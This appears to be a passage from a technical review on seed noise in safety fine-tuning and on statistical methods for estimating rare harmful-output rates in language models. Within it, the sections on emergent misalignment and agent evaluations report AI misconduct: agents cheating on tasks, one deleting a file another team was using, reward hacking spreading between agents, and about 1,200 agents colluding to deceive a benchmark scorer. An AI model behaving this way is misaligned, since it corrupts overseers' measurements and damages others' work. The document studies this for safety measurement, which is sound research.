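A fine-tuning seed typically sets both the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights. Chang, Kuo and colleagues varied only the order in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). They started with 75 one-billion-parameter base models, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They then sampled 20 responses from each of the 150 resulting models to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals.

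The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples for 19%. The 19% share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and with so many responses, very little of that can be sampling noise. The share is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of 11% to 37%.

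Order had less effect on which prompts succeeded. Failure rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.98 between two models from the same pretraining run, and at 0.81 between models from different pretraining runs on the same data. A developer who always starts from the same base model will therefore not see the variation that comes from pretraining. That is appropriate if the procedure includes the choice of base model, but not if the developer wants to make a general claim about a fine-tuning dataset.

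Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, explains why the order of training examples can matter. Over a short stretch of plain gradient descent, reordering the examples changes the final weights by an amount proportional to the square of the step size. The AdamW optimizer keeps a running average of recent gradients, so an example seen early in the stretch influences more of the weight updates than one seen late. Reordering then changes the final weights in proportion to the step size itself, a much larger effect when steps are small.

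To see whether this could mislead a developer, Sweeney fine-tuned a small Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 random orders for each. At the middle of three learning rates, a comparison based on one run per mixture pointed the wrong way 33% of the time. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between orders and $\Delta$ the true difference, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level requires about

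$$n = 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per mixture, here about 65. Sweeney measured the loss on held-out text and not harmful output, but the formula applies to any score. With the 2-point standard deviation from Chang and colleagues' experiment, a developer would need 16 runs per procedure to detect a 2-point difference in harmfulness.

Repeated runs take a lot of compute for large models, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise from the last few checkpoints of a single run. However, those checkpoints share almost all of their training history, so the estimate can leave out differences between runs.

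### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow task. In the standard example, a model trained to write insecure code gives hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o. On eight questions from the original study, 7.5% of responses were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code.

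They also fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of each kind of code, using two seeds. Another model rated the fine-tuned models' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect of insecure code is the average rating after training on secure code minus the average after training on insecure code. This effect was statistically significant with both seeds in only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In three others it was significant with only one seed.

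A significant result with one seed and a non-significant result with another do not prove that the seeds differ. The reported p-values allow a rough direct comparison between seeds. The table includes the three inconsistent models and one that Schreiber and Goldstein classed as unaffected. Where a p-value is reported only as below 0.001, the calculation assumes that both seeds have the same standard error.

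| Model | Effect, one seed | Effect, other seed | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | 2.8 |

None of the three inconsistent models shows a clear difference between seeds. The strongest evidence of a difference comes from the supposedly unaffected model, where the effect changed direction, but one such result among 11 models could be chance.

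Cross-validation can miss misbehaviour that appears late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein identified the last checkpoint in each run of about 40 steps where the effect was not yet significant. For one large model, Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. For one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, it was step 36. Five-fold cross-validation of that run would have trained five models, each on 80% of the examples for about 34 steps, so all five might have seemed unaffected even though the model trained on all the data was affected. Cross-validation failed in the same way for the learner that needed more than 800 examples to find its function.

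Some behaviours appear only with certain seeds. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, researchers fine-tuned a model to imitate a different US president for each of several code strings, then tested it on strings for presidents missing from the training data. The model identified the missing presidents with only some seeds. In those runs, accuracy jumped from chance to perfect during the second epoch, with no matching change in the training loss. A standard deviation describes such results poorly. If one seed in five produced a harmful behaviour, a set of five runs would miss it 33% of the time.

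Small features of the data can also change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and on safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, and further training on risky advice did not bring the misalignment back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, renewed training on risky advice misaligned the model again.

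These experiments show that behaviour can depend strongly on the data, but they change a property of the whole dataset, such as the proportion of insecure code or long answers. Omitting a random fold leaves that proportion almost unchanged, so a procedure can be very sensitive to the kind of data it receives and still be stable in the sense of the theorems.

### How to measure the stability coefficient

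The stability coefficient $\beta$ measures the effect of changing the data while the seed stays fixed, so it is different from seed variation. None of the experiments above trains with and without part of the data, with the same seed for both runs.

For each seed, a developer could fine-tune one model on all 10,000 support exchanges and five more that each omit one of the five folds. The shared examples should keep the same relative order, which requires some care because omitting a fold normally reshuffles the rest. The models that omit a fold should train for as many steps as they would in cross-validation. To separate the effect of the missing content from that of shorter training, the developer could also replace the omitted fold with 2,000 new exchanges.

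Keeping the seed fixed does not make training fully repeatable. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more with the same seed, data and starting weights. After safety training, the copies' failure rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.84 with each other and with the original's, barely above the 0.81 for models with different seeds. Small variations in the order of arithmetic on graphics processors can build up over a long training run. Fine-tuning is much shorter and may diverge less, but the experiment still needs a control in which the developer repeats the full run unchanged.

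| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| All data, and one fold omitted, same seed | Effect of the fold plus hardware noise |
| All data, twice, same seed | Hardware noise |
| All data, two seeds | Seed variation plus hardware noise |

Every model then receives the same $N$ safety prompts, with $r$ independent responses to each. Let $a_i$ be the share of harmful responses to prompt $i$ from the model trained on all the data, and $b_i$ the share from the model that omitted a fold. Taking the loss to be the probability of a harmful response, an estimate of the squared average-case coefficient is

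$$\hat\beta_2^2 = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[(a_i-b_i)^2 - \frac{a_i(1-a_i)+b_i(1-b_i)}{r-1}\right].$$

The developer computes the same fraction for the control pair, subtracts it, and averages the result over folds and seeds. The subtraction removes the noise from sampling responses, which would otherwise make even two identical models appear different. The difference between the models' overall rates is also worth recording, because changes in individual verdicts can cancel out in those rates.

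Using the same prompts for both models makes the estimate of that difference much more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions, where the standard error of the difference between two models is about 6 percentage points with separate questions, 4 with shared questions, and 1 to 2 with shared questions and averaging over repeated answers. If the developer's two models both respond harmfully to about 78% of 2,000 prompts, and omitting a fold changes 5% of the verdicts, then the standard error of the difference with one response per prompt is 0.5 points on shared prompts and 1.3 on separate ones.

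With five seeds, the design takes 35 fine-tuning runs, because each seed needs one run on all the data, five with a fold omitted and one exact repeat. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 for each run of GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca, so 35 runs would cost about $600. The result would be an average for one dataset. Estimating the average-case coefficient in the theorems also requires other datasets from the same source.

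### From high rates to rare ones

Most of the harmful-output rates in these experiments are far above 1 in 10,000, and the spread at high rates does not determine the spread at low ones. Suppose the difference between Fraser and colleagues' two extreme seeds carried over to a procedure whose safer seed has a rate of 1 in 10,000. The other seed's rate would be 1.1 in 10,000 if the ratio between the rates stayed the same, and 1.7 in 10,000 if the ratio between the odds of harm stayed the same. It would be 3.2 in 10,000 if each response were harmful whenever a normally distributed score exceeded a threshold and the seed shifted that score by a fixed amount. The high-rate data fit all three assumptions equally well.

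The spread could also be much larger. With an average risk of 1 in 10,000, the standard deviation between runs could be as high as 1 percentage point. That would happen if one run in 10,000 produced a completely harmful model and the rest were harmless, and a handful of runs would almost certainly not include the harmful one.

Measuring the spread directly would take far more prompts than these experiments used. With a benchmark of 440 requests, a developer would usually find no harmful responses from any of the models, so the estimated variance between runs would be zero. A developer would need about 450,000 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1.7 in 10,000.

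## How rare harm rates are measured in current models

In most public evaluations of current models, a developer or an outside laboratory runs one model on a set of tests and estimates its harm rate as the share it fails. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker has reports on 78 models, all tested in the form their developers released. OpenAI also tests candidate models before release. If training continues after these tests, the figures describe an earlier checkpoint, not the model customers use.

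None of the evaluations and methods described below cross-validates a fine-tuned language model. Cross-validation appears only once. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, explain that Wu and Hilton used leave-one-out to fit a three-parameter curve that corrects estimates of very small probabilities. Refitting such a curve many times takes almost no compute, unlike refitting a language model.

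### What 25 scenarios can show

One of Gray Swan's benchmarks measures how often agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) cheat on ordinary work. The published rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. It ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using.

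Running 25 scenarios five times each gives 125 runs, so one cheating run would produce a rate of exactly 0.8%. Some other published rates, such as 4.1%, are not multiples of 1/125, so either some scenarios have several variants or some runs are missing. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a 95% interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give.

The benchmark clearly separates the best model from the worst. Even if the five runs of each scenario always agree, leaving only 25 independent results, Hoeffding's inequality puts GPT-6.2 Astra's rate below 26% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's above 38%, each at 95% confidence. The order among the best models is much less certain. With 125 runs each, rates of 0.8% and 4% mean one cheating run and five. If two models were equally likely to cheat, six cheating runs would be split between them at least that unevenly about a fifth of the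 time. So few runs also provide almost no information about rare behaviour, because an agent that cheats once in 10,000 runs on average has only a 1.2% chance of cheating in any of 125 runs.

These limits apply to scenarios like the ones Gray Swan wrote. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the 25 scenarios are a random sample from a larger collection, but researchers chose them deliberately, and several share an environment.

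A larger number of attempts does not solve this problem. In Gray Swan's public competition of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break various models' safeguards, and 2.8% succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be less than 0.01 percentage points. But the average participant made more than 1,200 attempts and could learn from each one. The 2.8% rate also applies to people competing to break a model, and ordinary users will cause failures far less often.

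Rates from different evaluations may also have different denominators. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that cheating accounted for 37.1% of all passes. Since the models passed 41.5% of the time, cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with the 0.3% found in an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST, but the NIST figure is a share of logs, not passes. The study ran each model once per task and prompt. One model never cheated under the baseline prompt, but with only 23 runs, its true rate could be as high as 12%.

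Automatic judges are a further source of error. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to find cheating in its evaluations and checked the model against examples that people had identified. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases.

### Importance sampling

To measure much lower rates without millions of samples, a developer can draw responses from a model that is often harmful and then correct for the difference between the two models. Fix one prompt. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the tested model gives response $x$, let $q(x)$ be the same probability for the less safe model, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

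$$p = \sum_x p_0(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p_0(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the less safe model, with each harmful response weighted by $p_0(x)/q(x)$. The developer draws $K$ responses from that model, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by $K$. This estimate is unbiased if the less safe model can produce every harmful response that the tested model can.

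Suppose the tested model responds harmfully 1 time in 10,000 and the less safe model does so half the time. If all the harmful responses have the same weight, that weight is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Out of 100 responses from the less safe model, about 50 are harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is a tenth of the rate, and direct sampling would need about a million responses for the same precision.

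The method can fail badly if the less safe model mostly produces one kind of harm. Suppose half of the tested model's harmful responses give dangerous instructions and half contain threats. The less safe model gives instructions half the time but makes a threat only once in a million responses. Almost every sample of 100 responses will then contain no threats, and the estimate will be about 0.5 in 10,000, with a misleadingly small standard error. About one such sample in 10,000 will contain a threat, whose weight of 50 will push the estimate to about 50%. The estimate is right on average, but a developer who runs the method once will almost certainly get about half the true rate.

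In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build the less safe model by steering, which means adding a vector to the tested model's internal activations to make refusal less likely. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can mix the steered model's word probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few words. The best setting would generate harmful responses in proportion to their probability under the tested model, making every weight equal $p$. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, so Angell and colleagues use 10% of the prompts to search for the closest available setting.

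One study tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Importance sampling estimates from 1,000 responses per request mostly agreed with the direct estimates from 10,000.

The check is weak for the rarest harms. A request with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing no harmful responses in 10,000 attempts, and Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful responses out of the comparison. The remaining requests with that true rate would have an average direct estimate of about 1.6 in 10,000, so agreement at this level cannot confirm an estimate precisely. Some of the reported probabilities are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is impossible to check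 directly.

Each of these probabilities is for random responses to a single prompt, and rewording the prompt can change the probability greatly. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 in 10 million, but for a reworded version it was 28%. To estimate an overall harmful-output rate, the developer must also average over a random sample of prompts, and importance sampling does not reduce the number of prompts needed. If one prompt in 1,000 caused all the harm, a sample of 313 would miss every such prompt 73% of the time, however precisely the developer measured the harm rate for each sampled prompt.

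### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a severity score $S$ in place of a yes-or-no verdict. If severity counts as harmful from $L_m$ upwards, and $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_m$ are rising levels, then

$$\Pr(S \ge L_m) = \Pr(S \ge L_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m}\Pr(S \ge L_j \mid S \ge L_{j-1}).$$

Suppose the developer tests 1,000 random prompts and sets the first level at the score that the worst 100 reach. The developer then makes small random changes to those 100 prompts to produce 900 new ones, accepting or rejecting each change by a rule that preserves the original relative probabilities of prompts that reach the level. This gives 1,000 prompts that reach the first level. The developer repeats the step twice more, each time with the worst 100, and finds that 100 of the last 1,000 prompts reach the harmful level. The estimate is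 $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000, after 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 tests.

If the tests at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 19% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 278,000 tests to match that. In practice, many of the later prompts are derived from the same few earlier ones, so the error is larger. The method also relies on scores rising as prompts get closer to causing harm. If a model is harmful only when a prompt contains a particular code phrase, and scores zero otherwise, the worst prompts at the first level are no closer to the phrase than the rest.

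Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use splitting in a system called RareTrap. RareTrap estimates a probability over prompts. For the open models, it always takes the most likely next word, so the responses are not random. It builds artificial prompts by drawing 200 random numbers, turning them into 40 points in the space that a small language model uses to represent words or word fragments, and picking the word or fragment nearest each point. Small changes to the numbers give related prompts, which splitting requires.

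RareTrap looks for extremely long or repetitive responses, which waste computing power, not for dangerous content. Eshra and colleagues ran it on ten open models and two commercial ones. The minimum of 200 evaluations given in the abstract was enough only when at least 20 of the first 200 prompts caused the behaviour, as happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. At such rates ordinary counting works, and RareTrap just reports the count. The table shows some estimates of how often a response reaches 20,000 tokens (words or word fragments), with the same prompt distribution for every model.

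| Model | Estimated probability | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 200 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 3,700 |

In four cases, Eshra and colleagues also estimated the probability by direct sampling, and the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those checks covered. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts, so the model's low figure partly reflects the filter.

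The measured rate depended heavily on the prompt distribution. One Nemotron model gave over-long responses to 55% of prompts built from its own word representations, but to only 0.9% of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore say the probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Redirecting effort as the model writes

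Weighted ensemble sampling applies a similar idea to the responses to one prompt. Suppose the tested model has begun 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them seem to be heading towards harm. Those ten have a total weight of 0.01. The developer replaces them with 500 copies drawn at random from the ten, each with a weight of 0.00002, and cuts the other 990 to 500, which keep their total weight of 0.99. The model then continues all 1,000 separately. If five of the 500 copies end in harm and none of the other responses do, the estimated probability of harm is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

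In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) prove that this estimate is unbiased even if the early signs are useless, because every word comes from the tested model and copying preserves the total weight. The signs affect only the estimate's precision. Their best versions first group responses by the model's internal activations, and later by a score for how harmful the text is so far.

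In 1,048,576 direct samples from one story opening, a small model wrote 13 toxic continuations, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, one version of the method had an average estimate within 1% of that rate over 40 runs. This agreement is limited evidence of the method's accuracy because the direct estimate rests on so few toxic stories that its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. Single runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.1 in 100,000, more than the rate itself, and the 40 runs together used over 570,000 samples.

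Liu and colleagues calculate that their best versions were about twice as efficient as direct sampling. A version that grouped responses by the harm score alone was less than half as efficient. On the same story and with the same number of responses, the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, compared with about 2.9 for direct sampling. The method's large savings on harmful requests therefore do not extend to every task.

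Weighted ensembles have an advantage over importance sampling when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability of harm from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, and reused the old samples to estimate the new rate. Importance sampling, which had concentrated on the most toxic stories, underestimated the new rate by 58%, while the best weighted ensemble was within about 1%.

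### Scoring estimates down to 1 in a billion

Comparing methods at even lower probabilities requires a suitable measure of error. Squared error hardly distinguishes an estimate of zero from a correct estimate of 1 in a billion. Squared error on a logarithmic scale treats all orders of magnitude alike, but it is infinite when the estimate is zero, and it favours estimates that are too low on average. For example, if an analyst thinks rates of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely, the mean is about 1 in 20,000, but the estimate that minimises the expected squared error on the logarithmic scale is 1 in 100,000.

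Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses for a true rate $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$:

$$L(p, \hat p) = \int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^a}\,dt.$$

These are proper scoring rules, meaning that an uncertain analyst minimises the expected loss by reporting the mean. The derivative with respect to $\hat p$ is $(\hat p - p)/(\hat p+\varepsilon)^a$, which averages to zero over the possible values of $p$ only when $\hat p$ equals their mean. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite for an estimate of zero. The exponent $a$ sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, an estimate ten times too low has the same loss as one ten times too high when $a = 1.5$, but nearly five times the loss when $a = 2$.

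One study tested several methods for estimating the probability that a particular token would be a model's top prediction for a random input. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers, and the only randomness was in the choice of input. The true probabilities, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs, ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Even with that many inputs, the rarest tokens would each be the top prediction only about four times.

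Their own method applies splitting to the model's internal activations instead of to text. At $a = 1.5$, it had the lowest loss for two of the three models and nearly tied for the lowest on the other. At $a = 2$, an older method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who mainly worries about missing a danger might therefore choose a less accurate method. Importance sampling over inputs often failed to find any input that triggered the token, and returned zero.

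Splitting on activations replaces the missing inputs with an assumption about how activations are distributed. Parulekar and Liu fit a heavy-tailed distribution to a sample of activations, and the accuracy of the estimates depends on that fit. When they used a normal distribution instead, the median loss during tuning was about five times as high. The method has also only predicted single tokens in very small models, a much narrower task than estimating how often a chat model gives a harmful answer.

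### Forecasting from a smaller sample

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst prompts will be once millions of people use the model. If a share $F(\tau)$ of prompts have a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ random prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

A small evaluation contains none of the most dangerous prompts, so the developer has to extrapolate $F$. Suppose that, of 1,000 test prompts, 100 have a harm probability above 1 in a million, ten above 1 in 100,000 and one above 1 in 10,000. If this pattern continued, 1 prompt in 100,000 would have a harm probability above 1%. A sample of 1,000 prompts would have a 1% chance of including at least one such prompt, compared with 63% for 100,000 prompts and almost 100% for a million.

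Jones and colleagues, a team that included researchers at Anthropic, developed a forecasting method of this kind in 2025 using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They forecast the highest risk among a set of prompts, where a prompt's risk is the probability that the model gives a harmful response to it. Because they had no data beyond the largest risks in the evaluation, they assumed that the tail of the distribution keeps the same shape there. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues also used the probability of one fixed, handwritten response as a substitute for each prompt's risk, because sampling enough responses would have taken too much compute.

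Angell and colleagues used importance sampling estimates instead. They took 309 harmful requests, each reworded in 25 ways, put 30% of the 7,725 prompts in an evaluation set and forecast the worst risks among the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the random split left most requests with rewordings in both sets, and the remaining set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set. In real use, a developer would have to forecast risks for entirely new requests, and perhaps for a thousand times as many of them.

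### Retraining changes the answer

Each of these methods measures one fixed model. The probability $p_0(x)$ in importance sampling comes from the model's current weights. Splitting runs that model on every new prompt, and a weighted ensemble uses it to continue every response. When the developer fine-tunes again, the weights change and the old estimate no longer applies.

The developer may be able to reuse the responses drawn from the steered model by recalculating their weights with the retrained model's probabilities. This avoids generating new text, but it is still a new measurement, and it will miss any new kind of harm that the steered model rarely produces.

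A developer could reuse an old estimate for the new model, with an error margin of $\beta$, if a stability guarantee showed that retraining changed the probability of harm by no more than a known $\beta$. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, $\beta$ would have to be well below 1 in 10,000, and none of these methods provides such a guarantee. They also do little to reduce the number of training runs needed to estimate a procedure's average risk, because a handful of runs may produce none of the rare harmful models, however precisely the developer measures each one.

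### Test prompts and real use

An interval for the harm rate on test prompts does not apply to prompts of a different kind. Williams and colleagues point out that models can also generally recognise safety tests as tests. In their method, which they call deployment simulation, a new model continues real conversations, and the predicted rates can then be compared with those observed after release. The predictions cover both prompts and responses, on the assumption that future conversations will resemble past ones.

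OpenAI's deployment simulation study used about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). The median error was a factor of 1.5, which would turn a true rate of 10 in 100,000 into an estimate of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were about tenfold. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation was better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common, and was right 92% of the time.

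These errors occurred even though the prompts came from real users. A developer who finds no harm in 10,000 simulated conversations can put the rate in the simulation below 3 in 10,000. Allowing for a tenfold error in the simulation raises that limit to 30 in 10,000, which is the limit that 1,000 harm-free conversations drawn from real use would give. The error could also be larger, because tenfold is only the largest seen for a few models from one company.

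The simulation also cannot reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. At that rate, 1.3 million responses would contain only six or seven cases. Importance sampling could estimate lower rates for each conversation, but it would not show whether future users will have the same conversations.

An agent's harm rate may depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a tenth of agents in a real system had a cheating neighbour, about 6% would cheat overall at those rates, three times the rate measured by testing only agents without such neighbours. Even on a new problem with no record of earlier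 work, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

The binomial formula requires independent results, and results are also not independent when agents influence one another. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark, exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive its automatic scorer. An interval that treated them as 1,200 independent tests would have been too narrow even for the benchmark itself.
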